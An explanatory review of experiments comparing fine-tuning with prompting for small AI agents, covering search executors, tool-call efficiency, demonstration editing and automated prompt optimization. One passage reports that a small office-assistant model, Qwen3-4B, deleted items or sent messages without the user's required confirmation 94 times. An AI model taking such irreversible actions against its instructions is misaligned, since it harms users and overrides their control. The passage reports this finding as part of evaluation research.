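*Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) traced a gap to one particular decision, whereas the weakness in Terminus-4B was spread over a whole report. To answer a question that needs several facts, a main agent breaks it into simple parts. A small model, the executor, looks up each part in a collection of Wikipedia articles and reports what it finds. Because a separate model, the same in every arm of the experiment, writes the final answer from these reports, any change in accuracy after swapping executors must come from the searching and reading.

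The untrained executor, Qwen3-1.7B, could usually turn a simple question into a search and extract the answer from the results, but it almost never tried again when the first search failed. On 3,000 training questions, it searched more than once in only 11 of 6,348 calls, or 0.17%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a frontier model given the same prompt and role, did so in 40% of its calls.

The small model's prompt states three times that it must search again if the evidence is insufficient or unclear. This makes its failure harder to blame on the wording than the untrained terminal subagent's failure. Still, the prompt contains no example of a second search, whereas the main agent's prompt has two complete worked examples. Cai and colleagues didn't test whether an example would have helped.

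Cai and colleagues trained the executor on two kinds of demonstrations. The first were correct runs with a single search, some from the frontier model and some from the untrained small model itself, so that training wouldn't damage what the small model already did well. The second were correct runs in which the frontier model searched twice. Many second searches are unnecessary, and a model trained on them would learn to search when it didn't need to. The researchers therefore reran the frontier model on each of these cases with a limit of one search, and kept the two-search demonstration only if the limited run failed.

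The filter is a small ablation, since it removes the second search and checks whether the answer is still correct. It is imperfect because a run can also fail by chance. If a single search were enough 80% of the time, one rerun would still let about a fifth of such cases through. After filtering, 2,168 training records remained.

Cai and colleagues tested the executors on 3,869 questions, four times each. They counted exact matches with the reference answer and had a language model judge whether each answer was right in substance.

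| Executor | Exact match, DeepSeek-V4-Flash as main agent | Judged correct, same main agent | Exact match, GLM-5.1 as main agent | Judged correct, same main agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 39.2% | 57.4% | 38.9% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 41.8% | 61.7% | 42.5% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.8% | 61.2% | 42.1% | 63.2% |

Fine-tuning closed the gap to the frontier executor with both main agents, but prompting a larger model did not. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the main agent, an untrained Qwen3-32B scored 40.5% on exact match and 59.5% according to the judge. These scores were lower than those of the fine-tuned model, which has about a twentieth as many parameters.

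The results on the five question sets fit the idea that second searches matter. Fine-tuning made practically no difference on PopQA, which has simple questions about single facts. On MuSiQue, where each answer requires several linked facts, the share of answers judged correct rose from 35.4% to 41.1%. But part of that gain could come from better search terms or better reading of the results. Training a model on only the single-search demonstrations would test the idea directly.

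The fine-tuned executor used 4,758 tokens on average, 37% fewer than the larger frontier executor's 7,577. That comparison doesn't include the untrained executor, which stopped after one search nearly every time, so fine-tuning probably made its runs longer. Like the untrained terminal subagent, the untrained executor used few tokens because it did too little of the task.

Training on search doesn't necessarily help, either. Cai and colleagues also tried Qwen3-8B-SearchR1, a larger model trained with RL to answer whole questions by searching. It used 2.2 times as many tokens as the fine-tuned 1.7B model and got nearly as many exact matches, but its score from the judge was the lowest, below even the untrained 1.7B model's. Cai and colleagues suspect it kept trying to plan and break down questions the main agent had already broken down.

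The 11 cases show that the untrained small model could search a second time, but not that it could do so well. RL alone would hardly ever have had a second search to reinforce, since only about 1.4% of groups of eight attempts would contain one. To test the skills involved separately, researchers could show the untrained model the results of a failed search and ask only whether they contain the answer, then separately ask it to suggest a better search. If it can do both, it has the necessary skills but fails to use them during a run. If it mistakes irrelevant passages for an answer, no instruction to search again will help, because it doesn't know when to follow it.

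In another experiment, a small model also broke rules that its prompt stated plainly. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, tested Qwen3-4B as an office assistant with 18 tools for email, calendars and tasks. Its instructions required the user's confirmation before any action it could not undo. In the main test, the untrained model deleted things or sent messages without confirmation 94 times. SFT raised its overall success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of tasks and from 52% to 81% on a harder set with new kinds. The trained model also wrote about a third as many tokens.

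The improvement in following the rule only partly carried over to new tools. In an online shop whose tools weren't in the training data, the fine-tuned model asked first much less often. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that it had tied asking first to particular tool names. Training here seems to have taught specific associations more than it brought out a general ability to obey the rule. However, the prompt wasn't ideal, because by default the tool descriptions didn't say which actions were irreversible, so the model had to infer this from what each tool did.

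### A failure of format and a gain in cost

Some failures have little to do with the task. *LiteSearch-VL* (Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra, 2026) tested small models that answer questions about images by searching the web. The untrained 2-billion-parameter model gave no usable response on 1,237 of 1,240 questions. Supervised fine-tuning raised its average accuracy across four benchmarks from 0.1% to 28.4%, which looks like a new ability.

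The untrained model failed one run even though it found the correct answer. The question asked for the name of a plant with pink seed pods. The model searched for the image, then for the name that came up, and correctly wrote that the plant was *Dodonaea viscosa*. But it didn't put the sentence inside the tag that marks a final response, so the scaffold stopped the run and recorded no answer. The fine-tuned model made the same kinds of searches and put its answer in the tag.

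Khaki and colleagues accordingly describe the main effect of SFT as teaching the model to behave as an agent. They don't say how many of the other 1,236 failures also contained a correct answer, and some probably had deeper causes. Even after SFT, the 2B model gave no answer on 514 questions. A simple further arm would accept untagged answers, or have the scaffold prompt the model for the missing tag, much as Garg and colleagues' scaffold does for a missing report. If accuracy rose sharply, the original score of 0.1% would mostly reflect the scoring rule.

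The results for the 4-billion-parameter version support this reading. Before training, it already used the format on many questions and scored 25.6%. SFT raised its score only to 29.0%, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so the improvement could be due to chance. The same training raised the smaller model's score by 28 points, to nearly the same level as the larger model's.

In *String*, Song, Kwak and Chang (2026) built a system that presents every application to an agent as a text document with a few standard commands. They fine-tuned four models, two of them far above the small range, on records of agents using the system in practice, and tested them on 20 new tasks. The gain from fine-tuning was mostly in cost.

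| Model | Tasks solved, before and after | Tokens written per task, before and after | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 12 → 14 | 346 → 122 | 65% |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 13 → 16 | 183 → 39 | 79% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17 → 17 | 419 → 202 | 52% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 16 → 18 | 200 → 44 | 78% |

With only 20 tasks, gains of two or three could easily be due to chance. All four models used far fewer tokens, including the one that solved no more tasks than before. Song and colleagues attribute this to fewer exploratory steps, badly formed commands and retries. If they are right, the untrained models could already work out how to use the system but had to do so again on every task.

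A prompt could plausibly supply much of that knowledge. The system's standing description of itself is only 53 tokens long, and a page of instructions with sample commands might save the untrained models most of their exploring. It would also lengthen the text that the model reads at every step, but the table would not show this because it includes only the tokens a model writes. Song and colleagues call the experiment an initial proof of concept. All the training records came from a single deployment. The models may also have learned a terser style from those records, which would reduce the token count even if they took the same steps.

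### How much one failed prompt proves

These experiments show that fine-tuning beat one particular prompt, but another prompt might have matched it. The less often reasonable prompts fail when a better one exists, the more strongly one failed prompt suggests that none would work.

Let $m$ be the probability of such a miss. If no practical prompt works, the tested prompt is certain to fail. Bayes' rule then gives

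$$\frac{P(\text{no prompt works} \mid \text{failure})}{P(\text{some prompt works} \mid \text{failure})} = \frac{1}{m} \times \frac{P(\text{no prompt works})}{P(\text{some prompt works})}.$$

If reasonable prompts fail half the time when a working prompt exists, a failure doubles the odds that no prompt works. Someone who had put the chance that no prompt works at 50% would raise it to 67%. If reasonable prompts fail only one time in ten when a working prompt exists, the same failure would raise the chance from 50% to 91%.

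Zhou and colleagues' results for Llama-4-Maverick suggest that misses are common. All four workflows were serious attempts, based on published methods or the researchers' own design, but two reached only about a third of the best one's success rate. The workflows differed in their scaffolds as well as their prompts, and four results from one large model are a very rough guide to small models. Still, these results make it hard to defend a value of $m$ close to zero.

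The failures don't all deserve the same weight. Rewording the instruction is less likely to help when the prompt already states the required behaviour several times, as in Cai and colleagues' system. Adding examples or changing the scaffold is more promising in such cases. The terminal subagent's prompt omits the criteria for success, so it has much more room for improvement. For the 2B image-search model, parsing its answers more leniently might help more than even a perfect prompt.

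The comparisons also put more effort into the trained models than the untrained ones. Cai and colleagues gave the fine-tuned executor 2,168 selected records, and Terminus-4B learned from thousands of graded tasks as well as demonstrations. The untrained models got a prompt that no one had adjusted using the same data. A fairer test would let the prompt writer study the training examples, try many prompts on them, and keep the best one before anyone looked at the test tasks.

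Several failed prompts are stronger evidence than one that a model lacks an ability. If five prompts failed independently, and each had a 50% chance of missing an ability the model had, the odds that it lacks the ability would rise by a factor of 32. But prompts by the same person tend to share assumptions about what the model needs in a prompt, so the fifth failure adds much less evidence than the first. Variety matters more than number, so five rewordings of one instruction are weaker evidence than a set that includes an example of a good report, an explicit checklist and a different division of the work.

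## Experiments that ask for shorter runs by prompt instead of by training

If an agent's only fault is that it takes too many steps, the easiest remedy would be to tell it to take fewer. The Terminus-4B experiments did not test such an instruction, but several other groups have compared one with training that favours short runs. The instruction is hard to follow because the agent has to judge during a run which steps it can skip.

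### A search agent told to use fewer tools

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, tried both approaches on Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open model that its developers had already trained as a web-search agent. It has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The prompting arm, Prompt Control, adds one instruction to the agent's system prompt, the text that comes before every question.

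Xie and colleagues tested three wordings. The first asked the agent to be as efficient as possible and to solve the problem with the fewest searches and tool calls. The second prohibited redundant calls, told the agent not to use tools for things it already knew, and asked for concise reasoning. The third asked it to minimise tokens and tool calls and to avoid inefficient searches and page visits. They used the third in their main comparison because it slightly reduced tool use without an immediate collapse in accuracy.

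On XBench-DeepSearch, a set of open-ended search questions, the original agent answered 71.3% correctly and averaged 14.26 rounds of tool calls. With the instruction, it answered 67.6% correctly and averaged 12.50 rounds. After SlimSearcher's training, it answered 79.0% correctly and averaged 5.92 rounds. Dividing the average rounds by the share of correct answers gives 20.0 rounds per correct answer for the original agent, 18.5 with the instruction and 7.5 after training.

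The other three benchmarks were GAIA; BrowseComp, where the agent has to find facts through long chains of web pages; and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions.

| Benchmark | Version of the agent | Correct answers | Rounds per question | Rounds per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Original | 68.2% | 20.56 | 30.1 |
| GAIA | Prompt Control | 66.3% | 18.70 | 28.2 |
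| GAIA | Trained | 70.9% | 10.61 | 15.0 |
| BrowseComp | Original | 41.0% | 63.70 | 155.4 |
| BrowseComp | Prompt Control | 37.3% | 62.80 | 168.4 |
| BrowseComp | Trained | 44.7% | 47.63 | 106.6 |
| HLE | Original | 35.8% | 23.92 | 66.8 |
| HLE | Prompt Control | 34.9% | 23.91 | 68.5 |
| HLE | Trained | 37.6% | 19.82 | 52.7 |

The prompt reduced the number of rounds by 12% on XBench-DeepSearch and 9% on GAIA, but barely reduced it on the two benchmarks with the longest runs, where the agent wrote slightly more tokens than without the instruction. Accuracy fell on all four benchmarks, though on GAIA by only about two of 103 questions. Where the agent cut steps, it seems to have cut some useful ones along with the wasteful ones.

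The same Prompt Control figures for XBench-DeepSearch and BrowseComp also appear in *WebClipper* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping team. The two papers therefore share one experiment and don't confirm each other. *WebClipper* describes the instruction as a request to avoid irrelevant information and repeated checking and to control the number of tool calls, which leaves some doubt about the exact wording used.

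The main limit of the comparison is that the agent had already been trained to search. Xie and colleagues attribute the prompt's failure to verbose habits ingrained by earlier training. Overriding those habits is a different task from steering a model that hasn't been trained to search. They also trained such a model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, but ran Prompt Control only on Tongyi-DeepResearch. Both models have far more total parameters than a small model, so the result may not carry over to a 4-billion-parameter model.

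The three prompts also contain no example of a short run, no numerical limit and no rule for deciding when the evidence is good enough. Elsewhere, in *EfficientSkill* (2026), automatically optimised instructions reduced output tokens in 11 of 12 test settings while preserving or improving accuracy. Prompt Control is therefore good evidence that plainly asking this agent to keep its runs short doesn't work, but weak evidence about more carefully designed prompts.

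### How to reward a short run without rewarding a guess

SlimSearcher's training has two stages. For supervised fine-tuning, Xie and colleagues ran each question four times and dropped the questions that the agent always or never answered correctly. They then collected several trajectories for each remaining question and kept the correct one with the best combined score for using few tool calls and few tokens.

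For reinforcement learning, the agent attempted each question eight times, and each attempt earned the reward

$$R = r_{\text{correct}} \cdot r_{\text{tool}} \cdot r_{\text{len}}.$$

The first factor is a gate, equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The tool score compares the attempt's number of calls, $C$, with the number in the cheapest correct attempt at the same question, $C_{\min}$:

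$$r_{\text{tool}} = \frac{2e^{-\delta}}{e^{-\delta} + 1}, \qquad \delta = \frac{C - C_{\min}}{C_{\min}}.$$

The token score $r_{\text{len}}$ has the same form, with tokens in place of calls. If a correct attempt makes 12 calls and the cheapest correct one makes 6, then $\delta = 1$ and the tool score is $0.736/1.368$, or about 0.54. Here are four invented attempts at one question:

| Outcome | Tool calls | Tokens written | Tool score | Token score | Reward |
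|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 6,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | 12 | 9,000 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Correct | 18 | 12,000 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Wrong | 1 | 500 | – | – | 0 |

If the reward measured only correctness, the three correct attempts would get the same score, and the model would learn nothing from a group in which every attempt was correct. With relative scores, it can still learn from such groups. Relative scores also avoid penalizing long attempts at hard questions, since an attempt with 40 calls still gets the full score if no correct attempt used fewer calls or tokens.

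The formula works badly when an attempt guesses the right answer without any tool call, because $C_{\min}$ is then zero. Xie and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but every correct attempt at the same question that did search still gets a tool score of practically zero, which can wipe out its reward.

In ablations on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the agent trained without the correctness gate learned to answer at once, with 0.07 tool calls per question on GAIA and 13.6% accuracy, compared with 20.13 calls and 69.9% for the full method. Without the efficiency scores, runs on BrowseComp grew from 65.5 rounds after supervised fine-tuning to 74.1 after RL, while the full method shortened them to 47.2.

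Supervised fine-tuning alone did not reliably shorten runs. It reduced Tongyi-DeepResearch's runs on XBench-DeepSearch from 14.3 to 10.2 rounds, but lengthened them on GAIA from 20.6 to 21.8 and on HLE from 23.9 to 27.2. Most of the reduction came from RL, which gave the agent's own wasteful attempts lower rewards than its efficient ones.

### Small models that keep searching after they have the answer

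Choi, Han and Lee (2026), in *JET*, made a similar comparison with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, each with 8 billion parameters. The models acted as agents, answering questions about a code repository by searching and reading its files. After every step, the researchers made the agent answer immediately, and a judge model scored the answer. The average score levelled off while many runs were still going. In one run, the answer after three tool calls scored higher than the final answer after 26 more.

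These agents often kept going long after they could have given an equally good answer. Choi and colleagues tried to make them stop earlier with Budget Tracker, an existing prompting method that tells the agent its budget of tool calls and updates it on how many are left. They also tried asking a frontier model after each step whether the agent knew enough to answer. They judged these methods to be either ineffective or costly.

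Their own method, JET, cuts each recorded run at the first step that reaches the run's highest score. It adds a short explanation of why the information gathered by then is enough, then fine-tunes the model with five times the usual weight on that explanation. Models trained on their own shortened runs made 11–33% fewer tool calls and largely kept their scores. Ordinary SFT on a stronger model's runs also taught the models to search too long, as the stronger model did. Training on JET versions of the same runs led to 18–28% fewer calls than ordinary SFT.

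The prompting arm was weaker than it could have been. Its budget was 29 tool calls, but the scaffold already stopped every run at 30 steps, so the prompt ruled out almost nothing. A budget of 10 would have been a more serious attempt to shorten the runs. Training also used information missing from the prompt, because the judge's scores showed where each run could have stopped.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, using five prompts that ranged from making tool use mandatory to forbidding it. The tasks ranged from trivial sums to problems that were nearly impossible without a tool. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" hardly changed anything. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly reduced tool use by 0.46 calls per task on average, but lowered accuracy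 by 8.4 points. Accuracy fell most on the hard tasks, where the models skipped calls they needed.

The models' internal states contained better information about whether a task needed a tool than their behaviour suggested. Sun and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict this from a model's internal activations just before it responded. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89–96% of the time, depending on the model. They then used the probe's prediction to start the model's response with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." This saved 0.48 tool calls per task, about as many as the "sparingly" prompt, and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points.

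This is consistent with the model having an ability that the tested prompts fail to bring out. The added sentence is ordinary text and the weights don't change, but choosing the right sentence for each task took a classifier trained on 900 labelled examples. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so its accuracy alone doesn't prove that the model "knows" when it needs a tool. The improvement after adding the sentence is stronger evidence, at least that the model can act well on a correct hint. The fine-tuning recipes Sun and colleagues tried, with 900 and 6,000 examples, didn't consistently reduce tool calls.

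### Asking for terse reasoning

Another way to save tokens is to ask an agent to think in fewer words. *Chain of Draft* (2025) introduced a prompt that tells a model to reduce its reasoning to minimal notes. The prompt was meant for problems that a model solves in a single response, such as arithmetic puzzles.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, tried the prompt in an agent loop, where Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking used search tools to answer factual questions about images. Without the prompt, it answered 66.7% correctly. With prompted limits on reasoning ranging from 5 words to 5,000 tokens per step, accuracy fell by about 22 points and token use rose to six to eight times the original level.

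Chen and colleagues explain that the agent starts calling tools before it has worked out what it needs to find. Leaving out a few dozen words of planning can then lead to a poorly aimed search, a long page of irrelevant results and another search. In a single response, no tool results accumulate, so terse reasoning saves tokens directly.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. If brevity alone caused the loss, performance should recover as the limit loosens, since a limit of 5,000 tokens per step should hardly restrict the agent. But Chen and colleagues report the same broad loss across the whole range of limits. Something else in the prompt, perhaps the style of reasoning it calls for, may have disrupted a model that its developers had trained to think at length. Chen and colleagues also ran this comparison on only one of their four benchmarks.

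### What shorter demonstrations teach

If prompting doesn't shorten runs, a developer could shorten the demonstrations and train on those. How the developer shortens them turns out to matter more than how much. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their model on four versions of the same collection of trajectories:

| Demonstrations | Messages per edited demonstration | Messages per run after training | Accuracy after training |
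|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 11.8 | 23.9 | 48.4% |
| Another model deletes steps it considers redundant | 8.3 | 27.3 | 44.3% |
| Delete only steps whose results nothing later uses | 9.6 | 15.9 | 50.0% |
| Also merge parallel steps and rewrite the reasoning | 9.2 | 14.3 | 48.1% |

The shortest demonstrations led to the longest runs. Chen and colleagues found that the model learns to invent sources when a demonstration still cites facts from a deleted step. Their better methods first map how the steps depend on each other, so that nothing in the edited run refers to missing evidence.

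Wang and colleagues also saw accuracy fall when they trained Tongyi-DeepResearch on runs from which a large model had deleted seemingly redundant steps. Rounds on XBench-DeepSearch dropped from 14.3 to 8.9, but accuracy dropped from 71.3% to 60.3%, a bigger loss than Prompt Control caused. After training on runs with dependency-based deletion and rewritten reasoning, the agent kept its accuracy and used 10.8 rounds.

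They also fine-tuned a small agent, WebExplorer-8B, on the carefully edited runs. On GAIA its accuracy rose from 37.2% to 40.7% and its rounds fell from 12.9 to 8.2. On HLE its rounds fell by half. This result is better evidence about small models than the Prompt Control comparison, although it has no prompting arm.

Training on short demonstrations may not help much, even when the demonstrations are sound. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (Cao, Sathe and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 redid its longer runs with the original run in view, which reduced their average length from 4.98 to 2.65 steps. Qwen3-4B scored 66.4% on multi-step factual questions after training on the shorter runs, compared with 66.6% after ordinary SFT. Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.0% with the shorter runs and 61.6% with ordinary SFT. The comparison covers only accuracy,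 so it doesn't show whether the trained models' own runs became shorter.

One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 had already seen which searches worked and could go straight to them, while a student facing a new question doesn't know which will work. The short runs also contain few examples of recovering from a failed search, which is where Cao and colleagues found that small agents get stuck. Their students tended to repeat nearly the same query turn after turn, and the repetition was worse in smaller models.

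Their alternative trains on the student's own mistakes. After ordinary SFT, the student attempts each training question, and a program measures how closely each turn resembles an earlier one. Further training then makes the teacher's run more probable relative to the student's, with a stronger effect when the student repeated itself more or got the answer wrong. Across eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced turns by 11.6% and tokens by 20.7% compared with ordinary SFT, and raised accuracy by almost 5 points. Penalising repeated words during generation, which needs no training, did not produce similar gains and was harmful when the penalty was strong.

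### Cutting the length of coding runs from outside

A developer can also limit token use through the scaffold, even if the model would not limit it by itself. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this with RL on Qwen3.5-4B. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The last column below divides tokens per task by the share of tasks solved.

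| Version of the 4B agent | Tasks solved | Tokens per task | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.8% | 4.5 million | 13.7 million |
| Limit on turns | 29.0% | 3.0 million | 10.3 million |
| Old tool results hidden | 30.0% | 3.8 million | 12.7 million |
| Context pruned and summarised | 31.4% | 3.2 million | 10.2 million |
| RL, reward for solving only | 37.4% | 6.8 million | 18.2 million |
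| RL, SlimSearcher's reward | 37.6% | 6.3 million | 16.8 million |
| RL, Li and colleagues' method (HERO) | 40.0% | 4.5 million | 11.3 million |
| HERO with a limit on turns | 36.0% | 3.1 million | 8.6 million |

Li and colleagues conclude that training balances success rate and token use better than the training-free methods do, and their combined score supports this. That score divides the success rate by the square root of one plus the token count in millions, so it gives token use less weight than a measure of tokens per solved task would. Two of the training-free methods use fewer tokens per solved task than HERO, but they solve far fewer tasks. Training combined with a turn limit uses the fewest tokens per solved task.

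Tokens per solved task can mislead too, because an agent can lower this number by giving up early on hard tasks. When Li and colleagues removed the part of their method that prioritizes solving the task, the agent solved 29.2% of tasks, fewer than before training, but used just 7.2 million tokens per solved task.

SlimSearcher's reward worked much less well here than on web search. It raised token use by 40% over the original model, nearly as much as plain RL did. This is probably because a 4B model often fails these tasks, so many groups contain too few successes to compare their efficiency usefully. When only one of several attempts succeeds, it gets a tool score of 1 however long it was. HERO rewards efficiency only once more than 60% of the attempts at a task succeed. It also compares token use only among attempts with the same outcome, and penalises turns in which the model's uncertainty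 about every token is unusually low, since those turns often repeat earlier commands.

The trade-off also depends on the model. For the 9-billion-parameter version, HERO raised the share of solved tasks from 45.0% to 49.2% and reduced token use from 4.5 million to 3.5 million.

### Runs that became shorter without a reward for length

Training can also shorten runs when nobody asks for it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model just below the small range, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward depended only on the final answer. In one full-length training run with partial credit for overlapping words, tool calls fell from 6.6 to 3.4 per question and tokens from 6,435 to 3,694. With credit only for an exact match, runs shortened at first, then grew back to 6.2 calls and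 6,031 tokens.

Jayadas and colleagues suspect that the limit of 8,192 tokens acted as a hidden penalty on long runs. An agent that reaches the limit never gives an answer and scores zero. With partial credit, a roughly right answer scores above zero, so shorter runs earn more reward. With exact matching, a slightly wrong answer also scores zero, so the agent has much less to gain from finishing. Their evidence is correlational, and they didn't test the explanation directly by training with a different limit.

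The shorter runs used less compute, but they weren't why the model was accurate. Across checkpoints, the model usually scored higher when it made more tool calls, which is another reason to doubt that simply asking for fewer calls would improve a small agent.

In this study, replacing a verbose default prompt with a minimal one before any training raised the exact-match score 6.6-fold. Choosing the best of 12 variants raised it by a further factor of about 1.7, for a roughly elevenfold gain from prompting alone. The best RL run then multiplied the resulting score by 3.8. A baseline measured only with the default prompt would have been far too low, the same problem that Chandak and colleagues found in papers on RL.

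## Experiments in which better prompting closes the gap

A model that fails under one prompt can do far better under another, and some prompted agents come close to trained ones. A prompt writer with access to the training examples can include some of them in the prompt or study them to write better instructions.

### Choosing which past runs to show

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) pasted whole trajectories into the prompt of an agent running on GPT-4o, a large commercial model. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate nine simulated apps for tasks such as email, payments and shopping.

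The agent first attempted 147 practice tasks. A checker kept the successful runs, which served as examples for the unsolved tasks, and after several rounds the agent had solved 141. For each new task, a search program found stored runs with similar task descriptions and put them at the start of the prompt. When it picked two, it looked for a pair that together covered the whole task, because the two closest matches might both show the same part.

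| Examples in the prompt | Tasks solved | Tasks solved in repeated runs | Task groups with all three variants solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% | 15.2% | 21.9 |
| One fixed run, written by hand | 50.6% | 40.5% | 30.4% | 14.6 |
| One random run by the agent | 58.9% | 43.5% | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| One similar run | 64.0% | 57.1% | 44.6% | 13.4 |
| Two similar runs, chosen as a pair | 65.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% | 11.5 |

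Compared with the fixed example, the chosen pair raised reliability across repeated runs by 20.8 points and robustness across variants of a task by 23.2. A single similar run accounted for 16.6 and 14.2 of those points, respectively. The examples were GPT-4o's own successes, so they can't contain a skill it lacked, though they contain facts about the apps that it would otherwise have to look up. Testing with only the fixed example would have underestimated the model.

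The shorter runs were not cheaper, because the agent rereads the examples at every step. Each added trajectory adds about 100,000 tokens per task, and going from one to two raises the average cost of a task by 40%. Gupta and colleagues also tried short snippets. After each step, the search program looks for a stored thought that resembles the agent's latest one, then shows the step containing it and the following step at the end of the prompt for one turn. Snippets cost very little and usually helped, but the agent solved 65.8% of tasks with the chosen pair of trajectories whether or not snippets were added.

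The trained agents all used Qwen2.5-32B, while the prompted agent used GPT-4o. The best trained agent solved 71.3% of the tasks, and prompted GPT-4o beat the other ten. On a harder set with unfamiliar apps, the best trained agent solved 45.7% and prompted GPT-4o solved 38.7%. These results show that prompting a strong model can rival training a weaker one, but they don't show how well Qwen2.5-32B would have done with the same examples.

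In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same small models. One of their benchmarks was ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household jobs such as heating an object and putting it away. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 29.9% of the tasks with a bare prompt and 94.1% after LoRA fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, adding similar past runs to the prompt raised its success rate to 83.6%, closing about five sixths of the gap.

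These examples came from a scripted expert, so they could supply knowledge the model lacked. To test how far each method generalizes, Ferraz and colleagues fine-tuned models only on easy types of task, then tested them on new tasks of easy and hard types. In the table, "examples" means two retrieved runs.

| Model and task type | Examples only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, then examples at test time | Fine-tuning with examples in the training prompts |
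|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B, easy | 54.8% | 98.6% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Ministral 3-8B, hard | 47.5% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, easy | 81.6% | 86.3% | 89.0% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard | 70.5% | 21.3% | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| Gemma 3-4B, easy | 20.6% | 61.6% | 57.5% | 86.3% |
| Gemma 3-4B, hard | 4.9% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 73.8% |

On the hard types, examples beat fine-tuning for all three models, but the comparison favors the examples because they included runs of the hard types, which the fine-tuned models had never seen. When Ministral could retrieve only runs of the easy types, its success rate on hard tasks was 11.5%. Prompting here offers a way to use new information without retraining.

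Gemma, the smallest model, gained little from examples until it was trained on prompts that contained them. It then solved 73.8% of the hard tasks, partly because it had learned how to use examples. When a prompt with examples fails on a 4-billion-parameter model, the model may be unable to use the examples rather than unable to do the task.

### Rewriting the prompt automatically

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated the other approach, which is to study the examples and write better instructions. Their method (the name is short for Genetic-Pareto) starts with a simple prompt and builds up a pool of revised ones. Each round has four steps:

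1. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool and runs the system on three training tasks, recording the reasoning, tool calls and results.
2. A feedback program scores each run and explains the score in words. For a search task, it lists the documents that the system failed to find.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the trajectories and the feedback, works out what went wrong, and writes a revised prompt.
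4. If the revised prompt scores higher on the same three tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

Written feedback can carry much more information than a reward. If all of the terminal helper's reports are vague, a prompt writer can still learn what to add from a comment that the reports leave out the error messages.

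The "Pareto" part of the name refers to how GEPA picks the next prompt to revise. Suppose three prompts have these results on four validation tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Prompt B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Prompt C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

GEPA drops prompt A, because B does at least as well on every task and better on one. It keeps C, the only prompt that solves task 4. B leads on three tasks and C on one, so GEPA revises B with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. An optimizer that always revised the prompt with the best average would never revise C and might lose whatever lets it solve task 4. On four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, that greedy strategy improved the average score by 6.1 points, and GEPA's improved it by 12.4.

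One of the systems answers questions that need two searches. The starting prompt for the second search contains only the names of the inputs and an instruction to write a query. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model, adds that the first search usually covers only one of the things in the question, and that the new query should target what is missing instead of rephrasing the question. Targeting what is missing is close to the skill that Cai and colleagues' small search model seemed to lack, but here the scaffold always runs the second search, so the model never has to decide whether to search again.

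Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used for Terminus-4B, on Qwen3-8B. These are the test scores in the latest version of their paper:

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | After GRPO | After GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
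| PUPA (delegating without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts on every benchmark. It beat GEPA only on AIME, where its six-point lead amounts to about two of the 30 problems. Nearly all of GEPA's overall lead comes from the two benchmarks that involve searching for documents. Qwen3-8B wrote the revised prompts itself, so the gains didn't depend on instructions from a stronger model.

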